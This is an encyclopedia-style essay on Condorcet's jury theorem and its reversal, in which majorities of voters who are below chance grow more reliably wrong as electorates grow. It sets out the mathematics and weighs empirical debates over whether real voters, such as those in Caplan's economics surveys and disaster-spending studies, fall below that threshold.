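# Below-chance voter competence and the reversal of majority accuracy

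## The jury theorem and its reverse

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem in 1785, but later readers largely forgot it until the economist Duncan Black revived it in the 1950s. It is now a standard support for the view that democracy deserves its authority partly because it tends to find good answers. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) call it the "jewel in the crown" of the theorists who hold that view.

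The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows, so a nation of such voters would almost always choose the wrong option. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend majority rule therefore needs to explain why real voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether they are.

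### The theorem for two options

Each of $n$ voters votes for one of two options, with $n$ odd so that there are no ties. A voter's competence, $p$, is the probability of picking the correct option on a given question or class of questions. In the simplest version of the theorem, all voters have the same competence. Independence means that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. Majority accuracy, $P(n,p)$, is the probability that the majority chooses the correct option.

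A voter's competence varies with the kind of question. The same person may be right nine times in ten about whether a local bridge needs repair and three times in ten about what a change in interest rates will do to rents. Independence also requires more than a secret ballot. Secrecy stops voters from copying each other, but people who have never met still read the same newspapers, and a false report pushes them all toward the same wrong answer.

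The theorem also requires that one option be correct by some standard other than the vote itself. In a criminal trial, the standard is whether the defendant did it. In politics, whether a correct option exists is more contested, since many choices rest on values as well as facts, and some critics deny that values can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) replies that the theorem does not need universal moral truths, and that a standard a society has constructed for itself is enough if it exists before the vote.

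Majority accuracy is then a sum of binomial probabilities:

$$P(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. The factor $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a given set of $k$ voters is right and everyone else is wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts the sets of that size. The sum runs from a bare majority to unanimity. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648, slightly higher than the 0.6 for a single voter.

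The limit follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. Here the share of correct votes settles near $p$. If $p$ is above one half, that share ends up above one half too, and a share above one half is a correct majority. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, make the step exact with Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. The share of correct votes has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. The majority can be wrong only if the share falls short of its mean by more than $p-\tfrac12$, and Chebyshev's inequality caps the probability of that:

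$$1-P(n,p)\;\le\;\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,(p-\tfrac12)^{2}}$$

Since $n$ stands in the denominator and everything else is fixed, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as the group grows.

### The reversal

The reverse result needs no second proof. A voter who is right with probability $1-p$ is wrong with probability $p$. So a group of voters with competence $1-p$ votes for the wrong option exactly as reliably as a group with competence $p$ votes for the right one. With an odd number of voters one option or the other must have the majority, which gives

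$$P(n,1-p)=1-P(n,p)$$

If $P(n,p)$ tends to 1 as the group grows, $P(n,1-p)$ must tend to 0. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, state both results as a single theorem. When competence is above one half, majority accuracy rises as the group grows and tends to 1. When competence is below one half, accuracy falls as the group grows and tends to 0. When it is exactly one half, accuracy stays at one half whatever the group's size. One half is therefore the threshold for a two-option question, and a voter with lower competence is below chance, meaning less likely to be right than a fair coin.

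The table gives majority accuracy at three levels of competence. In each row, the first two results add up to one.

| Number of voters | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.247 |
| 51 | 0.557 | 0.443 | 0.074 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | 0.263 | below 0.001 |
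| 10,001 | 0.977 | 0.023 | below 0.001 |

When each voter has a competence of 0.40, the majority in a group of 101 is right about one time in fifty. At 0.49, a committee of eleven does almost as well as a coin toss, and the shortfall becomes clear only in much larger groups. The majority is right about a quarter of the time with 1,001 voters, about one time in 43 with 10,001, and roughly one time in eight billion with 100,001.

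Competence just one percentage point below chance has a large effect in large groups because the wrong option's expected lead grows faster than the random variation around it. At a competence of 0.49, the expected lead is two votes for every hundred cast, while the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of voters. Among 101 voters, the expected lead is about two votes and the typical variation about ten, so the right answer often wins by chance. Among 10,001 voters, the lead is about 200 and the variation about 100. Among a million, the lead is 20,000 and the variation 1,000, so random variation cannot plausibly overcome the lead.

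Larger electorates are sensitive to still smaller shortfalls. With a million voters, a competence of 0.499 lowers majority accuracy to about 0.023, and with a hundred million, 0.4999 has the same effect. The theorem's defenders often point out, correctly, that voters need to be only slightly better than chance for a national majority to be nearly infallible. An equally small shortfall below chance makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

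Something also follows about the best size for a group. Shteingart and colleagues work out what happens when two voters join a group of $n=2m+1$. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing group is split by a single vote. If the right option leads by one, the newcomers spoil the result when both of them are wrong. If the wrong option leads by one, they rescue it when both are right. Subtracting the first probability from the second leaves

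$$P(n+2,p)-P(n,p)=\binom{n}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Every factor is positive except possibly the last, $2p-1$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds one half, so that each additional pair of voters raises majority accuracy, and negative when $p$ is under one half, so that each additional pair lowers it. At a competence of 0.40, going from one voter to three lowers accuracy by 0.048, from 0.400 to 0.352 in the table. The best group of below-chance voters therefore has one member, who is still less accurate than a coin flip. The argument is only that a majority vote among such people would be worse than a dictator drawn from the same population, not that the dictator would govern well.

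### Ignorance and being below chance

The reversal is a separate claim from the familiar complaint that voters know very little about politics. Someone who knows nothing about a two-option question and guesses has a competence of exactly one half. A million such people have a majority accuracy of one half, so their vote is no better or worse a guide to the truth than a single coin toss.

A voter does worse than a coin toss only if something pulls them towards the wrong option. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) quotes Condorcet's reasoning from a 1976 English translation. If a voter "decides less well than one would at random", he argued, there must be a cause, and it can only be the voter's prejudices. According to Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, he used "prejudice" to mean a false belief that people had taken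 from authority and held on to passively. These beliefs included religious bigotry, mistakes in the moral and physical sciences, and injustices such as the use of torture to extract confessions. The mathematics applies whether or not voters are to blame for their errors. An honest intuition that fails on a certain kind of problem also lowers competence, as does a misleading piece of evidence that everyone has seen.

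The votes of below-chance voters are negatively correlated with the correct answer, so they carry information that random guesses do not. Someone who knew that 101 independent voters each had a competence of 0.40 could adopt the minority's choice and be right with probability 0.979.

Shteingart and colleagues explain that the jury theorem also underlies ensemble methods in machine learning, in which engineers train many weak classifiers on one problem and let them vote. Engineers who have examples with known answers can test each classifier and invert any that scores below one half, but an electorate has no such set of answers for testing voters.

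The effect of a small improvement in competence also depends on how close competence is to 0.5. Among 10,001 voters, a rise in competence from 0.49 to 0.50 lifts majority accuracy from 0.023 to 0.5, and a further rise to 0.51 lifts it to 0.977. Raising competence from 0.30 to 0.40 in the same electorate would still leave the majority wrong almost every time.

### Unequal voters

Real voters differ in competence, and the formula above assumes that they don't. Owen and colleagues removed the assumption. They allowed any distribution of competence whatever, kept independence, and proved that the average decides the limit. If average competence is above one half, majority accuracy tends to 1, and if it is below one half, majority accuracy tends to 0. The reason is much the same as before. Each independent vote adds only a little scatter, and the variance of the share of correct votes can never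 exceed $1/(4n)$ however unevenly competence is spread. So in a large group the share of correct votes sits close to average competence, and the majority goes with it. (The average has to stay a fixed distance from one half as the group grows. If it creeps towards one half instead, accuracy need not reach either extreme.)

One consequence is that an able minority may not be enough to make the majority reliable. Suppose that 30 percent of voters have a competence of 0.9 and the other 70 percent a competence of 0.3. Average competence is then 0.48, and in a large electorate the majority will almost always be wrong. Another consequence is that a small bloc can have a large effect when the other voters do no better than chance. Suppose that 98 percent of voters toss coins and the remaining 2 percent are always wrong. Average competence is then 0.49, and with 10,001 voters majority accuracy is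 about 0.02, nearly the same as if every voter had a competence of 0.49. A bloc of 2 percent that was always right would have the opposite effect.

Small groups can break the rule. Owen and colleagues give the example of a committee whose three members have competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0. The average is 0.48, yet the committee is right whenever the two better members are both right, which happens with probability 0.5184. Conversely, a committee with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 averages 0.52 but is right with probability only 0.4816. These exceptions fade as the group grows, unless the average is exactly one half. In that case, majority accuracy in a large group can lie anywhere from about 0.39 to about 0.61, depending on how competence is distributed. Accuracy is highest when just under half the members are always wrong and the others are almost always right. The majority is then right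 only if all the able members are right, and the probability of that approaches $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61, as the group grows.

When voters differ in competence, enlarging a group no longer always helps above the threshold or always hurts below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these differences as the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better, because newcomers may be much worse judges than the existing members. Likewise, a below-chance group can improve by admitting more competent people. The result in the limit still holds in full generality, and it is the result that matters for an electorate of millions.

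### More than two options

Important political decisions seldom come down to two options, so it matters whether the threshold of one half, and the reversal below it, also apply when there are more. List and Goodin examined plurality voting, in which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. They proved that, as the number of voters grows, the correct option's chance of winning tends to certainty if each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any particular wrong option, even if no voter is right more than half the time.

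In their example, each voter chooses among three options with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first option is correct. Each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, but in a large electorate the vote shares settle near 40, 35 and 25 percent, so the correct option comes first. The probability that it is the sole winner rises from 0.410 with 11 voters to 0.692 with 101 and 0.965 with 1,001.

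If the three probabilities stay the same but two labels are exchanged, so that each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.35 and a wrong option with probability 0.40, that wrong option is the sole winner among 1,001 voters with probability 0.965. The correct option then wins with probability at most 0.035, even though each voter picks it more than a third of the time and so does better than a random guess. With two options, any voter who does better than a random guess is also more likely to choose the correct option than the wrong one. With three or more, such a voter may still be more likely to choose a particular wrong option, and the outcome depends on which option voters are most likely to choose.

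The result therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. If there are $k$ options and wrong votes spread evenly over all the wrong ones, any competence above $1/k$ is enough, although convergence can be slow. With five options chosen with probabilities 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, the correct one, at 0.21, is the sole winner with a probability of only 0.308 even among 301 voters. If wrong votes concentrate on one option, a much higher competence can fail, since a correct option that each voter picks with probability 0.45 will lose a large election to a wrong one at 0.46. Extra options thus strengthen the case for majorities when people's mistakes are scattered, but help little when people share a prejudice, which tends to push their mistakes toward the same option. The reversal then carries over, and the most popular error wins with a probability that rises as the electorate grows.

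### Condorcet's and Laplace's warnings

Condorcet stated the reversal along with the theorem in 1785, in passages that Jeremy Waldron quotes at length in his contribution to the exchange by Estlund and colleagues. A very numerous assembly, Condorcet wrote, cannot consist of very enlightened men. Its members will probably combine great ignorance with many prejudices on a good number of subjects, so on many questions each voter's probability of being right will be below one half. On those questions, the larger the assembly, the greater the risk of a false decision. Because such prejudices may concern very important matters, he concluded that "it can be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people", and that a pure democracy would suit only a people far more enlightened than any known to history. He then named the matters that a large assembly could safely decide and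 recommended that it choose representatives for the rest.

Quotations of this argument tend to leave out its middle. The version in Peyre's lecture slides, *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (2017), moves directly from the ignorance and prejudice of large assemblies to the danger of giving a democratic constitution to *un peuple sans lumières*. It omits the two sentences about competence below one half and the growing risk of error. Without them, the passage reads like an aristocrat's general distrust of crowds, but in the treatise it is an application of the theorem.

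*Lumières* also meant more than schooling. In Daston's account, it combined knowledge with the habit of judging for oneself, and an enlightened person knew enough mathematics and science to resist charlatans and priests. A people without *lumières* therefore takes its beliefs from authority. By Condorcet's own reasoning about prejudice, such a people is liable to do worse than chance, while a merely uninformed people would do no better or worse than chance.

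Condorcet's warning conflates two effects of size. The first is the reversal itself, in which adding voters with a fixed competence below one half makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The second is a conjectured decline in members' average competence as an assembly grows. Waldron points out that this second effect works against the theorem even when competence is above one half, because the growth that raises majority accuracy also lowers the competence it depends on.

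A fall in competence as an assembly grows appears to matter less than one might expect until competence nears the threshold of 0.5. An assembly of 101 members with a competence of 0.60 has a majority accuracy of 0.979. If the assembly grows to 10,001 members and competence falls to 0.51, accuracy is still 0.977. At that same size, a competence of 0.49 gives an accuracy of 0.023.

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician and contemporary of Condorcet, repeated the warning for general readers in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of a work that grew out of a 1795 lecture. He writes that when an assembly is poorly informed about its subject, the question is delicate, or the truth runs against established prejudices, each voter may be more likely than not to err. The majority will then probably be wrong, and there is more reason to fear its decision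 the larger the assembly is. He therefore thought that assemblies should vote on subjects within the reach of most of their members.

In the next chapter, on courts, Laplace assumes that a judge's probability of being right lies between one half and one. Otherwise, he writes, the court's decision would be "as insignificant as chance". By his own argument about assemblies, however, a bench of judges who are each right less than half the time would do worse than chance, and a larger bench would do worse still. The assumption may be reasonable for trained judges weighing evidence, but he offers no measurement to support it.

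In 1988, after the theorem's revival, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld used it to interpret Jean-Jacques Rousseau's doctrine of the general will, according to which a vote of the citizens can reveal what is good for all of them. Waldron objected that the theorem "faces two ways" and cannot justify confidence in popular votes without separate grounds for placing average competence above one half. He found no such grounds in Rousseau, who held that the people always want the good but do not always see it.

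## The view that voters are systematically wrong on important questions

Waldron's objection does not settle how competent real voters are on average. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that voters' mistakes on economic questions lean heavily in one direction. He does not use the jury theorem, but the bias he describes would pull most voters towards the same wrong answer, as the reversal requires.

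### Shared errors and the price of a false belief

Random mistakes largely cancel in a big electorate. If some voters overestimate the benefits of immigration and about as many underestimate them, the few who know the facts can tip the result. Caplan accepts this arithmetic but argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters "gravitate to the same mistakes", so their errors add up rather than cancel.

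In a longer essay under the same title, he gives the example of an election in which two candidates compete over how far to protect domestic industry from imports. If voters misjudge protection at random, as many wrongly support it as wrongly oppose it, and the winning platform is the one an informed electorate would have picked. But if most voters overestimate what protection does for them, many people who would prefer the results of free trade vote against it while few make the opposite mistake, so the winner is too protectionist even by the median voter's own standards.

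Economists usually explain voters' mistakes by "rational ignorance": one vote almost never decides an election, so studying the issues isn't worth a voter's time. Caplan thinks this explains too little, because someone who merely lacked information would be unsure, yet people who have never studied trade are often certain about it and angry when an economist contradicts them. He proposes "rational irrationality", in which people get comfort and a sense of identity from some beliefs and keep them as long as doing so causes them little harm. Someone who underestimates the harms of heavy drinking can ruin his life, but a voter who is wrong about immigration lives under the same policy he would if he were right.

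Caplan works through an extreme case in his lecture notes, *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*. Each citizen would pay up to \$100 for the pleasure of believing that their country is invincible, and anyone who believes it votes for war. The war would cost each citizen \$100,000. If $q$ is the probability that a single vote decides the outcome, the belief has an expected cost of $q \times \$100{,}000$, which is below \$100 whenever $q$ is less than one in a thousand. In a national election $q$ is far smaller. So everyone believes, the vote for war is unanimous, and each citizen ends up \$99,900 worse off. Caplan compares this to pollution, since each voter enjoys the whole benefit of their false belief and bears almost none of the cost. The voters sincerely want policies that work, but they are wrong about which ones do.

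The theory explains why voters might fail to correct an error, but it does not establish that comforting beliefs are false. A voter whose comforting belief is true will vote correctly, even if comfort is the only reason for holding it. Competence falls below one half only if comforting beliefs are usually wrong on the questions that matter, and Caplan relies on survey data for this claim.

### What the public and economists told the surveyors

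In 1996 the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and a Harvard survey project ran the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. They put the same questions to 1,510 randomly chosen members of the public and 250 full-time economists with doctorates who specialised in domestic policy. In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, Caplan (2002) analysed 37 of the questions. The table gives average scores for five of them.

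| Question and scoring | Public | Economists | Public, adjusted | Economists, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is more responsible for the recent rise in gasoline prices? Oil companies seeking profit (0), supply and demand (1) | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Have trade agreements cost the US jobs (0), made little difference (1) or created jobs (2)? | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Are trade agreements bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2) for the economy? | 1.33 | 1.87 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
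| Are too many immigrants no reason (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2) why the economy is not doing better? | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| The same question about companies sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 1.65 | 0.85 |

Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases. Anti-market bias is a tendency to underrate what markets achieve, as when people blame a price rise on greed. Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underrate the gains from dealing with foreigners through trade or immigration. People with make-work bias treat jobs as the measure of prosperity and so see layoffs and labour-saving machines as losses, where economists see workers freed to produce something else. Pessimistic bias is a tendency to think the economy and its prospects are worse than they are.

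Critics of the profession could object that economists are well paid, secure in their jobs and fond of free markets, so perhaps the bias is theirs. Caplan addresses this objection in the adjusted columns, which come from a regression that pools economists and the public and controls for income, recent and expected income growth, job security, party, ideology, education, race, age and sex. He used it to compare a typical member of the public with a hypothetical economist who had the same traits, and he calls such hypothetical people the "enlightened public". Being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. Caplan estimates that economists' privileged circumstances account for less than 20 percent of the gap, and adjusting for ideology widens it slightly because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. With all the controls, the gaps shrink,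 some of them noticeably. On immigration, the difference falls from 1.01 points to 0.70.

Although the survey covered the general public, the registered voters in the sample held nearly the same beliefs as everyone else. Caplan found that registration made a significant difference on only one of the 37 questions.

### Whether the economists are right

None of this shows that the public was wrong unless the economists were right. Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist who replied to Caplan's 2006 essay, pointed out that a credential shows only that a person has learned what their teachers believe. Friedman wrote that Caplan would not defer to economists trained in the Soviet Union, so agreement among people with credentials cannot be the test of truth.

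Caplan answers that people generally trust experts in their own field, and that critics' specific challenges to economists' objectivity fail when he tests them. He adds that education in general moves people towards the economists' views. More schooling and economic training shift answers in the same direction on 19 of the 37 questions, and in opposite directions on only two. He concedes that schooling might be a kind of indoctrination, but thinks it more likely that educated people know more and think more clearly.

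Adjusting for income, party and other characteristics deals well with the charge that economists confuse their own interests with the country's, but it cannot answer Friedman's objection. The remaining difference is the effect of being an economist, and a doctrine taught in every graduate school would produce the same difference whether it was true or false. The case for the economists therefore has to rest on their arguments on each question, and on some questions those arguments are strong. For example, Caplan asks why gasoline prices ever fall if they rise because oil companies want more profit. One could still answer that the survey's two options are compatible, since companies seeking profit are part of how supply and demand set a price.

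David Estlund, also replying to Caplan, objected that political questions are partly moral. Someone can know how to slow inflation without knowing when it should be slowed. He doubted that economists or graduates would do better on a test that included the moral part, and gave racial justice in the decades before 1949 as a case where a whiter and more male electorate might well have done worse. Caplan replied that he had controlled for race and sex, and that opinion researchers have long found educated people to be more tolerant. Estlund answered that we now know to control for those traits, but others that matter may still be unknown. His objection is strongest against proposals to give the educated more power, which were his target, and weaker against the survey itself, since most of its questions concern causes and trends.

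The answers to a few questions can be checked without relying on experts. Caplan cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget and 14 percent named Social Security. Social Security was one of the two largest, while foreign aid took roughly one percent of the budget. Almost three times as many people chose foreign aid, a wrong answer, as chose Social Security, a right one, which is the pattern that makes large pluralities fail in List and Goodin's analysis. The 1996 surveyors also asked whether the average American's standard of living would rise or fall over the next five years. Slightly more of the public expected a fall than a rise, while the economists leaned clearly towards a rise. American incomes then grew through the late 1990s.

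Friedman also disagreed with Caplan about why voters make these mistakes. He argued that ignorance explains them without any appeal to irrationality, because the economists' arguments are counterintuitive and most people have never come across them. Caplan replied that ignorant people would keep an open mind, and that most people don't keep one about trade or religion. The dispute matters little for the jury theorem, since a false intuition that most people share puts them below chance whether or not they enjoy believing it.

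### A biased average and a wrong majority

Even if the economists are right on every question, the survey does not show that majorities would choose wrongly, because most of Caplan's evidence concerns averages, and an election depends on which option most voters choose. If a trade agreement would raise incomes by 10 percent and voters on average expect 4 percent, they are badly biased but will still vote for it.

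The scores in the table allow a rough check. When the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the average minus one equals the share of people who gave the top answer minus the share who gave the bottom one. The public's score of 1.33 on whether trade agreements are good for the economy therefore means that "good" led "bad" by 33 percentage points. The public was on the same side as the economists, though less enthusiastic. On whether the agreements had cost or created jobs, the same people scored 0.64, which means that "cost" led by 36 points. This put the public on the opposite side from most economists, and fewer than a third of the public can have given the answer that most economists favoured.

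Of the 37 questions, 17 have answers that point in opposite directions, such as good or bad, rising or falling. In the unadjusted figures, the public leaned the same way as the economists on ten of these and the opposite way on seven. In the adjusted figures, they leaned opposite ways on five. They did so in both sets of figures on four questions: the cause of the gasoline price rise, the effect of trade agreements on jobs, whether corporate downsizing was good for the economy, and the five-year outlook for living standards.

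The gasoline question comes closest to what the theorem describes. It had only two options, and the public's score of 0.26 means that about one person in four gave the economists' answer. If that answer was correct and voters were independent, a majority of 101 such people would be right less than once in a million votes. Immigration is a similar case with three options. Some 47 percent of the public called it a major reason for the economy's troubles, while 80 percent of economists called it no reason at all. The public's average score implies that at most about a quarter of the public gave the economists' answer. If the economists were right, the most popular answer was again wrong. But both cases come from one 1996 survey, the gasoline question concerns a single episode, and both judgments of error assume that the economists were right. For the survey as a whole, bias is well established,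 but competence below one half is the exception.

Americans also do not vote on such questions in federal elections. Loren Lomasky, another philosopher who replied to Caplan, observed that they choose between candidates, and that people who cannot name their representative can hardly be dictating policy. Caplan answered that politicians still gain by taking the popular side, because the minority who pay attention may reward them for it. In his 2002 article, though, he called the overall effect of mistaken economic beliefs on policy uncertain. Lomasky hoped, more modestly, that voters could at least throw out bad governments. To do that, voters must judge governments by their results, and political scientists have looked for places where they can check whether voters do.

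### Rewards for relief and none for preparedness

Governments do not cause natural disasters, but they can spend money both before and after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election returns from American counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending for the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning. They measured how the incumbent party's vote share in a county changed with each kind of spending over the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so that neither a county's usual politics nor a strong national economy could produce the result.

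An increase in disaster relief from \$1 to \$10 a person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the incumbent party, or roughly one extra vote for every \$27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. Voters ignored large preparedness projects as well as small ones. They ignored even projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so the lack of effect was not due to projects outlasting the presidents who began them. Voters also ignored relief spent on public purposes like clearing debris and rewarded only payments to individuals, so part of the explanation may be that people reward money they receive themselves.

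To estimate what this costs, Healy and Malhotra measured how much preparedness spending reduced later damage. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1 percent less damage in the next. Because damage far exceeded preparedness spending, this means an extra dollar of preparedness saved about \$7 within a single cycle. After allowing for interest and the projects' gradual wear, they put the total saving at about \$15. That figure is an average over past projects, and they warn that the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of \$3.05 billion a year on relief and \$195 million on preparedness.

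This is persuasive evidence of a harmful incentive, but weaker evidence that voters are below chance. Voters would have been reliably wrong if they had punished governments for preparing, but on average they did not respond, which is how people vote when they know nothing about a policy. Rewarding relief is also not a mistake in itself. Healy and Malhotra call it a sign of competence, and they do not claim to know the right balance between relief and preparedness spending. The harm comes from rewarding relief while ignoring preparedness, because a president who wants votes will then move money from preparedness to relief.

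Voters can answer correctly when asked directly about preparedness. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved \$4.1 billion in bonds for levees and flood control. But concern about flooding may fade. Late in 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood and hurricane protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the true decline may have been smaller.

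Later researchers disagree about whether voters undervalue preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators misread the public, which would support more preparedness. A study by Bechtel and Mannino, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), traces opposition to preparedness spending to missing information or to misconceptions about its advantages over relief. Of these two causes, only a widespread misconception could take voters below chance.

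### Punishing governments for bad luck

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, both political scientists, argue more broadly that voters who judge a government by results often fail to separate what it did from what merely happened while it was in office. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which emptied the resorts at the height of the season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the four Jersey Shore counties relative to the rest of the state. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, attribute this to "blind retrospection", meaning that people in economic pain punished an incumbent who had no control over the attacks. They also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and concluded that voters punished incumbents for them most of the time.

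Fowler and Hall (2016) tested the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* using all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012, and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. They also repeated the New Jersey comparison on nearly 600 state elections in which no shark had attacked anyone. The vote still shifted differently in coastal and inland counties, by a statistically significant amount, in 27 percent of those elections, compared with the about 5 percent expected by chance.

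Achen and Bartels replied that they had never made a claim about shark attacks in general. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they did serious economic damage and people explicitly blamed Wilson, neither of which is true of most attacks. They added that the comparisons without sharks showed only that many things influence elections, and that Fowler and Hall had not said what else could have shifted the Jersey Shore vote in 1916.

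The first reply is fair. The second is less convincing, because if coastal counties often swing this much on their own, a swing in 1916 is weak evidence of anything. Gelman (2019), in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*, also put the burden of proof on Achen and Bartels. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article in *American Politics Research*, continues the argument about the same election. JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* presents a rebuttal to a similar claim, that voters punish incumbents when the local college football team loses. Neither dispute concerns the drought findings, which Achen and Bartels complain that Fowler and Hall never addressed.

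Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, calls research on disasters more generally "deeply divided". Healy and Malhotra found no clear penalty for damage itself. Choi, Noy and Sedai (2025), in *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences*, used county data from the presidential elections of 1996 to 2020 and found that severe disasters reduced the incumbent party's vote. Presidential disaster declarations, which open the way to federal aid, made this loss substantially smaller, so voters seem to respond to the government's actions as well as to the disaster. But the declarations helped most in urban areas politically aligned with the president, which suggests partisanship as much as careful judgement.

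Some punishment may also be reasonable. Fowler and Hall cite an argument by Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg that a disaster shows how well a government prepares and responds, so a sensible voter might learn from it even though nobody in office caused it.

Even if voters blindly punish incumbents for droughts, this does not push average competence below one half, because droughts occur under good and bad governments alike. Suppose 52 percent of a large electorate would normally choose the better candidate, and a drought lowers the incumbent's vote share by 3 points. If the incumbent is the better candidate, 49 percent now choose correctly and the majority is wrong. If the challenger is better, 55 percent choose correctly and the majority is right by a wider margin. When the two cases are equally likely, a voter's average chance of being right is still 0.52, but the majority is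 right in only half of the drought elections. The jury theorem fails here because the drought moves all voters in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. If 56 percent would normally choose the better candidate, the same drought would change the margin but not the winner.

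## The view that electorates stay above the threshold

Many defenders of democracy accept that voters know little and share some mistakes, but expect average competence to stay above one half on most questions. Some of their arguments concern the individual voter, and others concern what happens when many people with different information, loyalties and habits of thought vote together.

### Guessing as a floor

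The simplest argument is that voters who merely guess are right half the time. A voter falls below one half only if misleading information outweighs the accurate information they have. On this view, ignorance is common, but a strong bias towards the wrong answer needs a special cause, which critics of majority rule have to identify.

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) support a cautious version of this view. Across all possible yes-or-no questions, a voter is plausibly right more often than wrong, because the evidence on most questions points the right way. The exceptions are questions where the evidence misleads. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, for example, a juror who ignores the footage is more likely to be right than one who studies it. But nobody has measured how often voters are right across all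 questions, and a good average would not ensure that they are more likely to be right than wrong on any particular one.

People without information also seldom guess at random. In *Let's Keep Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan points to the Brexit referendum, when British citizens vastly overestimated the number of EU immigrants in the country, overestimated Chinese investment and greatly underestimated EU investment. If they had been guessing at random, they would have erred about equally in both directions. These mistakes about quantities do not show that anyone voted the wrong way, but they suggest that the special cause is easy to find.

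Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models the absence of evidence about voters' competence by drawing each voter's competence independently at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. He proves that majority accuracy will then almost surely fail to approach certainty as the group grows. Average competence approaches one half, and the remaining surplus or shortfall of correct votes is no larger than the random variation in the count. In about two thirds of such electorates, majority accuracy would lie between 0.24 and 0.76 however many people voted. The coin argument alone therefore gives no reason to trust a majority more than a coin. Majority accuracy does not approach zero either, but a slight upward lean in the assumed distribution would make it approach certainty, and a slight downward lean would make it approach zero.

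### What an informed minority can absorb

A small group of voters who know the answer can decide the result when everyone else guesses, an effect political scientists call the miracle of aggregation. If 1 percent of 10,001 voters are informed, majority accuracy is about 0.84. With a million voters and the same informed share, the majority is practically certain to be right.

The others need not be quite at chance. Let a share $s$ of voters always be right, and let everyone else be right with probability $q$. A large majority tends to be right when average competence exceeds one half:

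$$s+(1-s)\,q>\tfrac12\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{\tfrac12-s}{1-s}$$

If 10 percent are always right, the others need a competence above $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.444.

| Share always right | Competence the others must exceed | Share of the others who can be always wrong if the rest guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.495 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.474 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.444 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 0.375 | 25.0% |
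| 30% | 0.286 | 42.9% |

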